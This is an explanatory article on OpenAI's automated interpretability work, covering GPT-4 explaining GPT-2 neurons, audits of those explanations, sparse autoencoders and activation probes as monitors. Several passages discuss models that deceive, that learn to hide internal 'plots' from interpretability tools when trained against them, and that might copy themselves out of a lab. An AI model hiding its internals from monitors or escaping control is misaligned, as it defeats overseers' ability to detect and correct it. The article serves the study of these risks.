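# OpenAI's bet on automated interpretability

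## Why OpenAI planned to use AI to interpret AI (2022–2023)

Automated interpretability uses AI models to produce and check explanations of what happens inside a neural network. OpenAI took it up in 2023 as part of a larger plan for AI systems to do most of the research on keeping later AI systems under human control. OpenAI hoped that human understanding of the models would then keep pace with their growth.

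A language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It contains many layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies numbers from earlier in the network by weights, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple function. This produces one number for each token, called the neuron's activation, and the neuron is active where that number is high. The weights are among the model's parameters, which training sets automatically by adjusting them in small steps to improve the predictions. The engineers who build a model can therefore read every number in it without knowing what any of them is for.

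Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a model. This matters for safety when people can't judge a model from its outputs alone. When OpenAI announced its first work on automation in May 2023, it gave the example of a model that relies on biased rules of thumb or engages in deception, which might be hard to detect from what it writes. In the simplest method, a person picks one neuron, collects passages on which it is active, and looks for what they have in common. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 25 working years to examine them all. By 2023, companies were training much larger networks, with hundreds of billions of parameters.

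Apart from speed, the difficulty is that an explanation can sound right and still be wrong about the model. OpenAI's researchers found a neuron in GPT-2 that was active on text about Canada. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), told Filan in a July 2023 podcast interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that this was only a correlation. Checking it would mean writing new text about Canada to see whether the neuron responds, trying neighbouring subjects to see whether it stays inactive, and editing Canada out of a passage to see whether the activation drops. Filan recalled earlier work on neurons that seemed to track a single subject in Wikipedia articles but turned out to be active on much else in other collections of text.

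Even those tests cover only what activates the neuron. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might be preparing the model to write a capital letter next, or it might be counting sentences. Both accounts fit the same activations, so researchers would have to intervene, by changing the activation and watching what the model then does, to tell them apart. An explanation can be plausible enough to convince its reader without being faithful, which requires that it correctly describe what the neuron does. The difference matters more when a language model writes the explanation, since it can produce a fluent and reasonable-sounding description of almost anything.

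### The argument for automation

OpenAI planned to use AI to interpret AI before it had a method for doing so. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, starts from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce outputs they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell good work from bad. But nobody can find every flaw in a large codebase, and a model trained on fallible ratings may learn to produce answers its raters want to hear.

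OpenAI planned to train models to help people with evaluation, and then to train models to do alignment research. It knew of no solution to the alignment problem that would scale indefinitely, and thought one would be very hard to find. So it set a more modest goal: to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than humans can, while humans shifted to reviewing the system's work.

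The plan relied heavily on the claim that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. OpenAI had some evidence for a related claim. On a summarisation task, people who saw criticisms written by a model found 50% more flaws than people without that help. This is encouraging for summaries, which a reader can check against the original, but research is harder to check. In an August 2023 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Leike conceded that peer reviewers have sometimes let fake results stand for decades.

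OpenAI's 2022 approach to alignment barely mentioned interpretability, listing it among the limitations as an area in which the company was "currently underinvested". Nine months later, OpenAI used GPT-4, then its strongest model, to write and score explanations of GPT-2's neurons, an early example of automated alignment research. Most of the explanations scored poorly. OpenAI continued because the approach "scales with the pace of AI development", since more capable models would write better explanations.

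OpenAI reasoned that a dangerous mechanism could be anywhere in a network, so someone had to examine every part. People were too slow for that, but a language model could do it, though badly at first. Its explanations would improve as it became more capable, and AI companies were going to make models more capable anyway. Understanding should then improve along with capability, without the need to train many human specialists.

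The last step assumes that explainers improve faster than the models they explain become harder to explain, a premise OpenAI did not state explicitly. The evidence in the May 2023 announcement was already mixed. Average scores rose with more capable explainers, but the technique worked poorly on larger subject models (the models being explained), possibly because their later layers are harder to describe.

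Leike gave a second reason for automating, which does not depend on the forecast. Useful interpretability has to be detailed enough to miss nothing important, and it has to cover the whole network. Human researchers had mostly managed one or the other. He told Filan that once someone has worked out how to do the detailed job, the way to extend it to the entire model is to automate it. The 2023 experiment also had an automatic score, so researchers could change the method, check whether the score changed, and try again. He liked that no human team had ever gone through a model neuron by neuron, because it had never made sense to hire one. He saw the experiment as a glimpse of what automated alignment research might look like.

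A model computes that score in place of a human judge, and he told 80,000 Hours that simply optimising it would probably not give you what you were looking for. The gap between plausible and faithful explanations therefore affects the score too.

### The Superalignment plan

In July 2023 OpenAI made the idea a formal programme. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. Its goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within four years. The team would first build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it at scale with large amounts of computing power.

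OpenAI planned to use five lines of research to make that automated researcher trustworthy, two of which concerned training. Scalable oversight meant using AI systems to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. Generalization meant studying whether a model that learns from tasks people can supervise will behave as intended on tasks they can't. Leike's team was testing this by splitting datasets into easy questions, which a small model gets right, and hard questions, which it gets wrong, then training on the easy ones and measuring performance on the hard ones.

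Automated interpretability belonged to the next stage, validation, where OpenAI paired it with robustness work. Robustness researchers would automate the search for problematic behaviour, and automated interpretability would search for "problematic internals". In the fifth line of work, adversarial testing, the team would test all the others by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its methods caught them. Leike wanted these models to be deceptive about something trivial, such as secretly running a Python command that does nothing, so that successful deception would do no harm.

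Leike told 80,000 Hours that training against the interpretability tools used for validation would probably make them useless. If a tool finds signs of a plot inside a model and developers train the model until the signs disappear, they may have removed the plot, or they may have taught the model to hide it from the tool. Leike added that a clean result is evidence of alignment only if you know that your techniques would have found a problem had there been one. Adversarial testing was one way to check this.

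He had modest expectations for interpretability despite its prominence, calling it "neither necessary, nor sufficient". He thought there was a good chance of solving alignment purely from behaviour, without understanding models internally, and he had no good explanation of how even complete interpretability would align a superintelligence. He wanted it to provide independent evidence. He told Filan that it would be really impressive to discover something new about a reward model (the network that turns human ratings into a training signal) of GPT-4's size. Researchers can measure and change every activation in a network, and he thought it would be crazy not to use that ability.

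OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the plan, over four years. Leike explained that the total included everything the company had access to and everything in its purchase orders, and he thought it plausible that the pledge exceeded all other investment in alignment combined. The team had about 20 people, and he did not expect it to pass 100. He planned to expand the work by running huge numbers of AI systems, which he called turning "compute into alignment". Automated interpretability suited this strategy well because it could easily use a lot of computing power to make progress.

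OpenAI does not seem to have kept the pledge. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the team never received anything close to 20% before OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. It also reported that executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. One of these people said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote on leaving that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". If these accounts are right, nobody has tried the plan at the scale OpenAI intended.

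### Whether the explainer can be trusted

Leike told Filan that he put the chance of some version of the plan aligning superintelligence at 85%. Many people thought the idea was circular, because an AI system that can do alignment research has to be clever, good at planning and well informed about how AI systems go wrong, and you would want such a system to be aligned before you relied on it. Mowshowitz (2023), in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, wrote that a human-level AI researcher "sounds like a dangerous system", and warned that testing for interpretability can lead models to disguise their internals. OpenAI had acknowledged much of this in 2022, when it listed as a limitation of its approach that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous.

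Leike replied that the AI helper could have a smaller job. It would only have to align the next generation of models, not a superintelligence, and those models could then help with the generation after. It also wouldn't need long-term goals if people broke the research into short tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment, and combined the results. That may waste some of the system's ability, but an in-house research assistant doesn't have to compete in a market. Developers could also measure whether models develop dangerous skills, such as copying themselves out of the lab, before the useful ones. Filan was not quite persuaded, because deciding what to work on next is a large part of alignment research, and that is hard to reconcile with small, self-contained tasks if the aim is to automate 99.9% of the work.

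Leike's reply is stronger for automated interpretability than for the plan as a whole. The explainer has a very narrow task, describing what a few dozen text snippets have in common, and it cannot alter the recorded activations used to score its explanation. An untrustworthy explainer is little concern when GPT-4 explains GPT-2. It is a greater concern when the explainer and subject are equally capable, or are copies of the same model, and the activations that matter are rare. An explanation could then omit the one context in which a neuron does something alarming and still score almost as well.

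Later opinion has not settled whether AI can do alignment research safely. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, judged that there is "a real shot" at it but that failure is "unfortunately plausible". Leike has since said, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models are not yet really superhuman.

### Whether labels add up to understanding

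The other main objection applies even if every explainer is honest. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for 80,000 Hours, said that results about single components struck him as "quite small things" that did not reveal a model's goals and intentions. Knowing that one neuron responds to Canada, along with 300,000 similar facts, does not obviously tell you whether the model is lying. Wiblin mentioned an alternative from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which is to have a model tell the truth many times and lie many times, then look for the parts of the network that differ. This targets lying directly and does not require a catalogue of neurons.

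Leike mostly agreed with this. He said there is no reason to assume in advance that a model uses human concepts, although it probably has some because they are useful. He argued for the catalogue because a few concepts, including deception and lying, matter a great deal for alignment, and a way to find them automatically would be a big win. On this view, the labels are an index that shows researchers where to look, and researchers still have to understand what they find there. The index helps only if its entries are right and the important ones are not missing, so the objection comes back to faithfulness.

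There may be no correct short label for a neuron, because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they activate on several unrelated concepts, and a single concept is usually spread over many neurons. When Filan asked whether it was more important to find a better unit to explain or a way to explain units in bulk, Leike said both were. He found it reasonable to think that the better unit would be much harder to find. OpenAI also said it wanted models to form, test and revise hypotheses about whole circuits, which are groups of neurons and other components that work together, as a human researcher does. In May 2023 the company wrote that it still had "a long way to go" before its techniques could reveal behaviour like dishonesty.

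## GPT-4 explains GPT-2's neurons, and Stanford researchers test the result (2023)

OpenAI first tried automated interpretability on GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied a three-step method to each of its 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 performed two of the steps. As the explainer model, it wrote an explanation of the neuron. Then, as the simulator model, it predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation alone.

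The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and recorded its activations. For each neuron, GPT-4 read five 64-token excerpts, with the neuron's activation listed beside every token, and wrote a short description of what the active tokens had in common, such as references to films and entertainment. The excerpts came from the 20 texts on which the neuron was most active, according to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024).

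In the second step, GPT-4 received this description and some text without the activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The third step calculated the explanation score, which is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. The score is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and around 0 if they are unrelated. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, so GPT-4 had to predict the pattern of the activations but not their scale.

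Most neurons are rarely active, so five random excerpts may contain nothing for the simulator to predict. OpenAI therefore also used a mixture of five random excerpts and five on which the neuron was highly active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that the mixture makes scores less noisy but biases them towards the neuron's strongest activations.

A good correlation does not prove that the simulated numbers capture anything GPT-2 XL depends on. To check this, the researchers replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model ran, and measured how far its predictions of the next token shifted. They compared this with the shift from fixing the neuron at its average activation:

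ablation score = 1 − (shift with simulated activations ÷ shift with average activation)

If the average shifts the predictions by 0.10 and the simulated activations shift them by 0.04, the score is 0.6. A score of 0 means the explanation was no more useful than a constant. This test took a lot of computing power and agreed reasonably well with the correlation, so the researchers mostly relied on the correlation. They also asked people to compare explanations, in case GPT-4 was passing information to itself in a form that humans couldn't read. People preferred explanations with higher scores.

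### Low scores for most neurons

Over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The Stanford researchers who later audited the data put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. The average score was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and scores were lower in deeper layers. OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting, and GPT-4 explained many of the interesting ones poorly.

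GPT-4's ability was only part of the problem. Contractors who wrote explanations by hand beat GPT-4, but their scores were low too. Either many of these neurons have no short description that predicts them well, or the simulator could not make use of a good one. (GPT-4 was also worse than people at simulating.)

Stronger explainers raised the scores only slowly, but Atkinson and Feucht write that scores "plummet" as the subject model grows. This is a particular problem if the explainer must be a model that people already trust. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* quotes a passage in which Bills and colleagues hoped to audit models for deception using "smaller trustworthy models". That would mean a weaker explainer and a larger subject, and each of those changes lowered the scores.

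One experiment suggested that part of the difficulty lay in the neurons themselves. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers, tried explaining directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. GPT-4 explained a random direction, an optimiser adjusted the weights to bring the direction's activations closer to the simulated ones, and the process repeated. In layer 10 the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for single neurons. The comparison favours the directions because the procedure optimised their score directly, but it showed that some combinations of neurons are much easier to describe than single neurons.

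A very crude rule can also beat an average of about 0.15. OpenAI's data files list each neuron's five most activating excerpts first. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tried a rule that predicts activity throughout those five excerpts and none in the others. The rule uses neither the explanation nor the text, yet it averaged 0.227 on 400 neurons, against 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so this result is not evidence that GPT-4 took the same shortcut. The explanations did carry some information, since a newer commercial model scored 0.197 with each neuron's own explanation and 0.017 when Chen shuffled the explanations among the neurons.

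### The "don't stop" neuron

A wrong explanation can also get a high score. Gao found a neuron that is active on "stop" at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "stop" is too broad but still scores well, as OpenAI researchers later noted in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

Precision and recall make the mistake visible. Precision is how often the neuron is active on the inputs an explanation picks out. Recall is the share of the neuron's active inputs that the explanation picks out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "stop" appears 1,000 times in ten million tokens of text, and the neuron is fully active on the 50 cases where "stop" follows "don't" or "can't" and inactive everywhere else. The explanation "stop" picks out all 50, so its recall is 100%. It also picks out 950 others, so its precision is 5%.

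On OpenAI's mixture of excerpts, the explanation would probably score a perfect 1. The five top excerpts each contain one "don't stop" or "can't stop", and the five random ones probably don't contain "stop" at all, so the simulator would mark five tokens out of 640 and the neuron would be active on the same five. If one random excerpt contained "stop" in another phrase, the simulator would mark six tokens and the score would still be 0.91. Over the full ten million tokens, the correlation would be only 0.22.

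The score therefore depends far more on recall than on precision, so it is better at catching explanations that are too narrow, a failure that the research group EleutherAI described in 2024, than ones that are too broad. For example, the explanation "stop after don't" would miss "can't stop", and its score would drop if one of the top excerpts contained that phrase. The OpenAI researchers warned that the bias towards broad explanations becomes more serious as the units under study become more specific, as happened when they trained larger sparse autoencoders.

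### The Stanford audit

In September 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a paper by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, mostly from Stanford University, made it clearer whether this case was rare or common. The researchers tested 300 explanations chosen at random from those that scored at least 0.8.

To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and write a sentence around each one. They then checked whether the neuron was active on them. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron was active and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the explanation. They also checked GPT-3.5's sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

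Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The neurons were inactive on about a third of the words that should have activated them according to the explanations, and half of the inputs that did activate them did not fit the explanations. The F1 score, an average that is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 0.56. When the researchers paired explanations with random neurons, F1 was zero, so in most cases GPT-4's explanations captured some of the neurons' actual behavior.

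Some errors followed a pattern that GPT-4 had missed. It explained one neuron as responding to days of the week, but the neuron was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it tended to be inactive on days that did not follow "on". Another neuron, which GPT-4 had linked to small changes, was about as active on big ones. Most often, though, the unexplained activity matched a separate concept with no clear link to the explanation, as you would expect from a polysemantic neuron.

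F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's scores, so higher-scoring explanations in this sample did not tend to be more accurate. However, all 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. Huang and colleagues also counted every activation above zero, while OpenAI had claimed to account only for a neuron's strongest activations. This difference may explain some of the low recall, but not the low precision, since even a very weak activation counted in the explanation's favour.

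The Stanford researchers gave an example of how a poor explanation can get an excellent score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and GPT-4 explains it as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation picks out is wrong, but the score drops only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If 1% of all texts contain "2001", the chance of that is 4.9%, so the explanation would get a perfect score about 95 times in 100. If only one text in 1,000 contains it, the chance is 0.5%, and it would take about 3,000 random texts to have a 95% chance of catching the error. The researchers avoided this problem by building their tests from the explanation itself, so that half of the precision tests for this neuron would contain "2001".

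### What happens when researchers change the neurons

Huang and colleagues also tested the explanations by intervening in the model. The model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the output to "2001".

Because GPT-2 XL spreads concepts over many neurons, the researchers worked mainly with groups of neurons. They chose common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, that covered about 80,000 of the explanations. They then found tasks that depended on each concept, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, and swapped the activations of the top 1%, then 6%, and so on up to all of them. They did the same with neurons chosen at random and with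 neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation had about as much effect as the random ones, so GPT-4's explanations were usually no better than random choice for deciding which parts of GPT-2 XL to edit. Numbers were an exception, but even there the neurons chosen by explanation had far less effect than those chosen by activation.

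Choosing neurons by their activations worked well enough to show that much of the fault lay in the explanations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect, so simple statistics could find neurons that mattered for these tasks. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers used the test sentences to choose those neurons. They never found a task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

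OpenAI's ablation score could not have shown this, because it measures whether simulated activations can replace real ones. They might do so even if nobody knows what the rest of the model uses the neuron for.

### The vagueness of English

Huang and colleagues also raised two objections that would apply even to a much better explainer. One is that English is too vague. GPT-4 explained one neuron as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether question marks count. More than 30% of the explanations contained the phrase "related to", as in "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'", which might cover only words that begin with those letters or every word with a negative prefix. People can ask a colleague to clarify a description, but readers of these explanations had no one to ask. The researchers suggested that a programming language might be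 a better medium.

Their own figures suggest that vagueness was a secondary problem. Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, are clear enough for a program to check. These explanations had a precision of 0.78, against 0.62 for the rest, so more than a fifth of their predictions were still wrong. Stricter languages also limit what explanations can describe. In 2024 OpenAI researchers tried explanations made of short word sequences with wildcards, which took little compute to test but could capture only very simple patterns.

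English explanations have since improved. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026) had AI agents run experiments on neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of those neurons. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was switched off, simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

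The 95% figure has the same weakness as the 2023 scores, because random text seldom contains the near misses that show that an explanation is too broad. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reported that automatic explanations still tended to be too broad. In a more demanding test, new text written from the description activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

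### The return to neurons

The other objection, which much of the field came to share, is that single neurons are the wrong thing to explain. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", citing a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers, including those at OpenAI, turned to sparse autoencoders to find better units.

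In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who came up with the idea for OpenAI's 2023 project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had been wrong to give up on neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. By its most generous measure, the 2023 project had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

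Cammarata credits the difference to better tools and more modern models, and thinks that much apparent polysemanticity comes from how neurons grow during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of what the neuron detects might conclude that it detects unrelated things.

The 90% figure is a preliminary estimate that depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues give some reason to ignore weak activations, because switching off the weakest 92% of activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

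In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, studied both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about who wrote one of the Gospels and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The two prompts have little in common, and an automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. OpenAI's 2023 method would probably miss such a neuron's role, because it was also based only on the input.

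In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which fits the Stanford team's failure to change behaviour through a single neuron. But the neurons involved mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a label can be right about a neuron that has little effect alone.

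Some evidence suggests that such labels are useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activate them and their effects on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

These results weaken the argument that the 2023 explanations of GPT-2 XL failed because neurons can't be explained, though they all come from newer models and don't make those explanations any more accurate. Cammarata also reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, which would be a marked change from 2023, when scores fell as the subject model grew.

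Larger models may still be harder to explain, even with an accurate label on every neuron, because an account of each prediction would be longer. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. The same group plans to test the 90% figure with a labelling study. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders also don't know whether the findings apply to leading companies' models, whose designs are not public.

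## Sparse autoencoders scaled to GPT-4, and what they were used for (2024–2025)

By 2024 OpenAI's researchers were using sparse autoencoders to look for better units than single neurons. Leo Gao's earlier directions were promising, but he had tuned them to fit an explanation, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its directions from a model's activations alone.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) set out the reasoning behind sparse autoencoders. Neurons tend to activate on every input, but any one passage involves only a few of the concepts a model knows. A paragraph about French contract law involves France and law but not baseball. If the model represents each concept as a direction, its activation on that paragraph should be roughly the sum of a few directions. A second network, the autoencoder, can try to learn those directions by reconstructing billions of activations, using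 only a few directions for each.

### How a TopK autoencoder works

An autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation x, which is a list of numbers from one point in the subject model, and computes one number for each latent. OpenAI's version then applies a rule named TopK, which keeps the k largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

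The decoder rebuilds the activation from the latents that remain:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

W_enc and W_dec are grids of weights, b_pre is an offset, and training determines all three. Each latent's direction is its column in W_dec. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers, x, and the rebuilt ones, x̂.

Suppose x is (3, 1, 2), the offset is zero, and the encoder gives six latents the values 1, 3, −1, 2.2, −0.4 and 1. With k = 2, TopK keeps the 3 and the 2.2. If the second latent's direction is (1, 0, 0) and the fourth's is (0, 0.6, 0.8), the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1.32, 1.76). The loss is 0² + 0.32² + 0.24² = 0.16. If the second latent is generally active on legal text and the fourth on text about France, a researcher could read this activation as "French law". But the loss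 measures only how closely the autoencoder rebuilds the activation, so training doesn't reward it for being readable.

Earlier designs kept most latents inactive by adding a loss term that penalized total activation. This penalty also shrank activations that should have been large. TopK removes the need for the penalty and lets researchers set the number of active latents directly.

Large autoencoders tend to waste much of their capacity because many of their latents stop activating. A latent that never ranks in the top k contributes nothing to the output, so the reconstruction loss does not update it. Researchers count a latent as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens. The largest autoencoder in Anthropic's May 2024 results on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. OpenAI's researchers found that up to 90% of latents could die without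 precautions. To prevent this, they initialized each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights, and added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

In June 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al.) reported an autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens of text. The activations came from a single point, five-sixths of the way through the network. Only 7% of the latents were dead.

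### Larger models need larger autoencoders

OpenAI's bet required interpretability tools to keep working as models grew. To test this, the researchers trained autoencoders on a series of models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's design. With the number of active latents fixed at 32, autoencoders for larger models needed more total latents to reach the same reconstruction error. The scaling exponent was also worse for larger models, so each increase in latents reduced the error by less.

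A small change in such an exponent can greatly change how many latents are needed to reduce the error. To use invented exponents, if the error is proportional to the number of latents raised to the power −0.2, halving it takes 32 times as many latents. If the power is −0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. Larger models might do better with more active latents per token, which this comparison did not allow.

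More computing power reduced the autoencoders' error, but slowly. The researchers fitted a curve to their GPT-4 results that includes some error no amount of compute would remove, perhaps because some of the activation is noise or has a structure that autoencoders can't capture. If the curve held far beyond the range they tested, an autoencoder trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still miss about 15% of the variation in the activations.

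The researchers also replaced the real activations with the reconstruction while GPT-4 ran, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. By the measure they preferred, GPT-4 became only as good as a model trained with about 10% of its compute. An older metric put the result at 98.2%, which made it look excellent.

Both figures measure the same damage. The older metric compares it with the damage from setting all the activations to zero, which cripples the model, so even a poor reconstruction looks good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4's prediction loss is 2.0, and that it rises to 12.0 with zeros and to 2.18 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction avoids 9.82 of the 10 points of damage, or 98.2%. But language models improve very slowly towards the end of training, so lowering the loss by the last 0.18 might take most of the compute. The 10% figure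 is more informative because it shows how much of its ability the model loses when a reconstruction from 16 million latents replaces the activations at just one point in the network.

OpenAI concluded that fully mapping the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of features, which it thought would be challenging even with its improved methods.

### Finding features without a good way to explain them

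Training an autoencoder requires no human judgement about individual latents, so OpenAI had automated the search for units to explain. But automating the explanations proved harder. The 2023 explanation score did not penalise broad descriptions enough, as with the "don't stop" neuron. This was a bigger problem for rare, specific latents. To catch the errors, GPT-4 would have to simulate each latent on a lot of text where it might wrongly predict activity. The researchers found this extremely compute-intensive, and they now had about 50 times as many units as in 2023.

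They turned to Neuron to Graph, or N2G, a method that needs less compute and describes a latent as a set of short word sequences. N2G takes up to 16 passages on which the latent is active and trims words from the start of each, stopping before the activation falls below half its original strength. It then blanks out the remaining words one at a time and replaces a word with a wildcard if the latent stays active without it. For a latent like the "don't stop" neuron, N2G should keep both words, because it tests what happens without "don't".

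N2G worked well for some latents and poorly for others. One explanation had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another had 0.06 and 0.05. The main results were also for GPT-2 small, a model with far simpler features. One of the GPT-4 features OpenAI displayed was for "phrases relating to things (especially humans) being flawed". A list of word patterns could hardly cover it, since the examples range from software with "warts" to corrupt churches. Even the English label is questionable, because one of the five passages praises something for its perfection. The feature may respond to both perfection and flaws.

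In a test close to the original aim of the bet, the researchers used N2G explanations to simulate every latent, rebuilt GPT-2 small's activations from the simulated values, and checked how well the model still predicted text. The explanations preserved more of its performance than a simple account based on pairs of words, and the results improved with larger and sparser autoencoders. They reported no such result for GPT-4. Most latents in GPT-2 small seemed interpretable to them, but a large share of the activations they sampled from GPT-4's latents did not fit a single concept. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it lacked "good ways to check the validity of interpretations".

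An autoencoder's average interpretability score can be high even when its most important latents are uninterpretable. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an extreme case, in which an autoencoder could have many easily explained latents for rare word pairs and a few uninterpretable ones that account for most of the reconstruction. They recommended giving more weight to latents that are active more often.

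Even an accurate explanation of a latent does not establish that the model uses the concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on small open models while holding parts of the autoencoders at or near random values. Automated explanations of these latents scored 0.87, against 0.90 for autoencoders trained normally. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. The result doesn't show that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing, because in one version each direction could still move some distance from its random starting point, which leaves room for real learning.

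Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to count how many an autoencoder recovered. OpenAI's TopK design did best of the four they tried. It recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. When some were much rarer than others, as in real text, it recovered 43%, almost all of them common ones, and the other designs recovered 7–9%. This suggests that trying to catalogue every concept may miss rare but dangerous ones.

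### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI published the autoencoder work a few weeks after disbanding the team that produced it. Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Kahn reported that OpenAI then reassigned the roughly 25 remaining staff. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, said the company would emphasise testing models in development over theoretical approaches to future ones.

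Fortune (2024) reported that Jeffrey Wu, John Schulman and Steven Bills had also left by late August. All three people who wrote OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan were then gone, as was the 2023 neuron study's first author. A smaller interpretability effort continued, and its next task was to find out whether the features were useful.

### Autoencoders as monitors

OpenAI said in its June 2024 announcement that it hoped features would soon help it monitor and steer its models. The usual way to monitor activations is with a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a property such as harassment. A probe can read either the raw activations or the latents of an autoencoder. If latents correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should not depend on accidental patterns in the training examples and should work better on unfamiliar text.

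Google DeepMind's researchers also expected this, but found the opposite in work published in March 2025. Smith and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and tested them on new datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The probe on raw activations scored 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did noticeably worse than the raw-activation probe on the new data. Further training of the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

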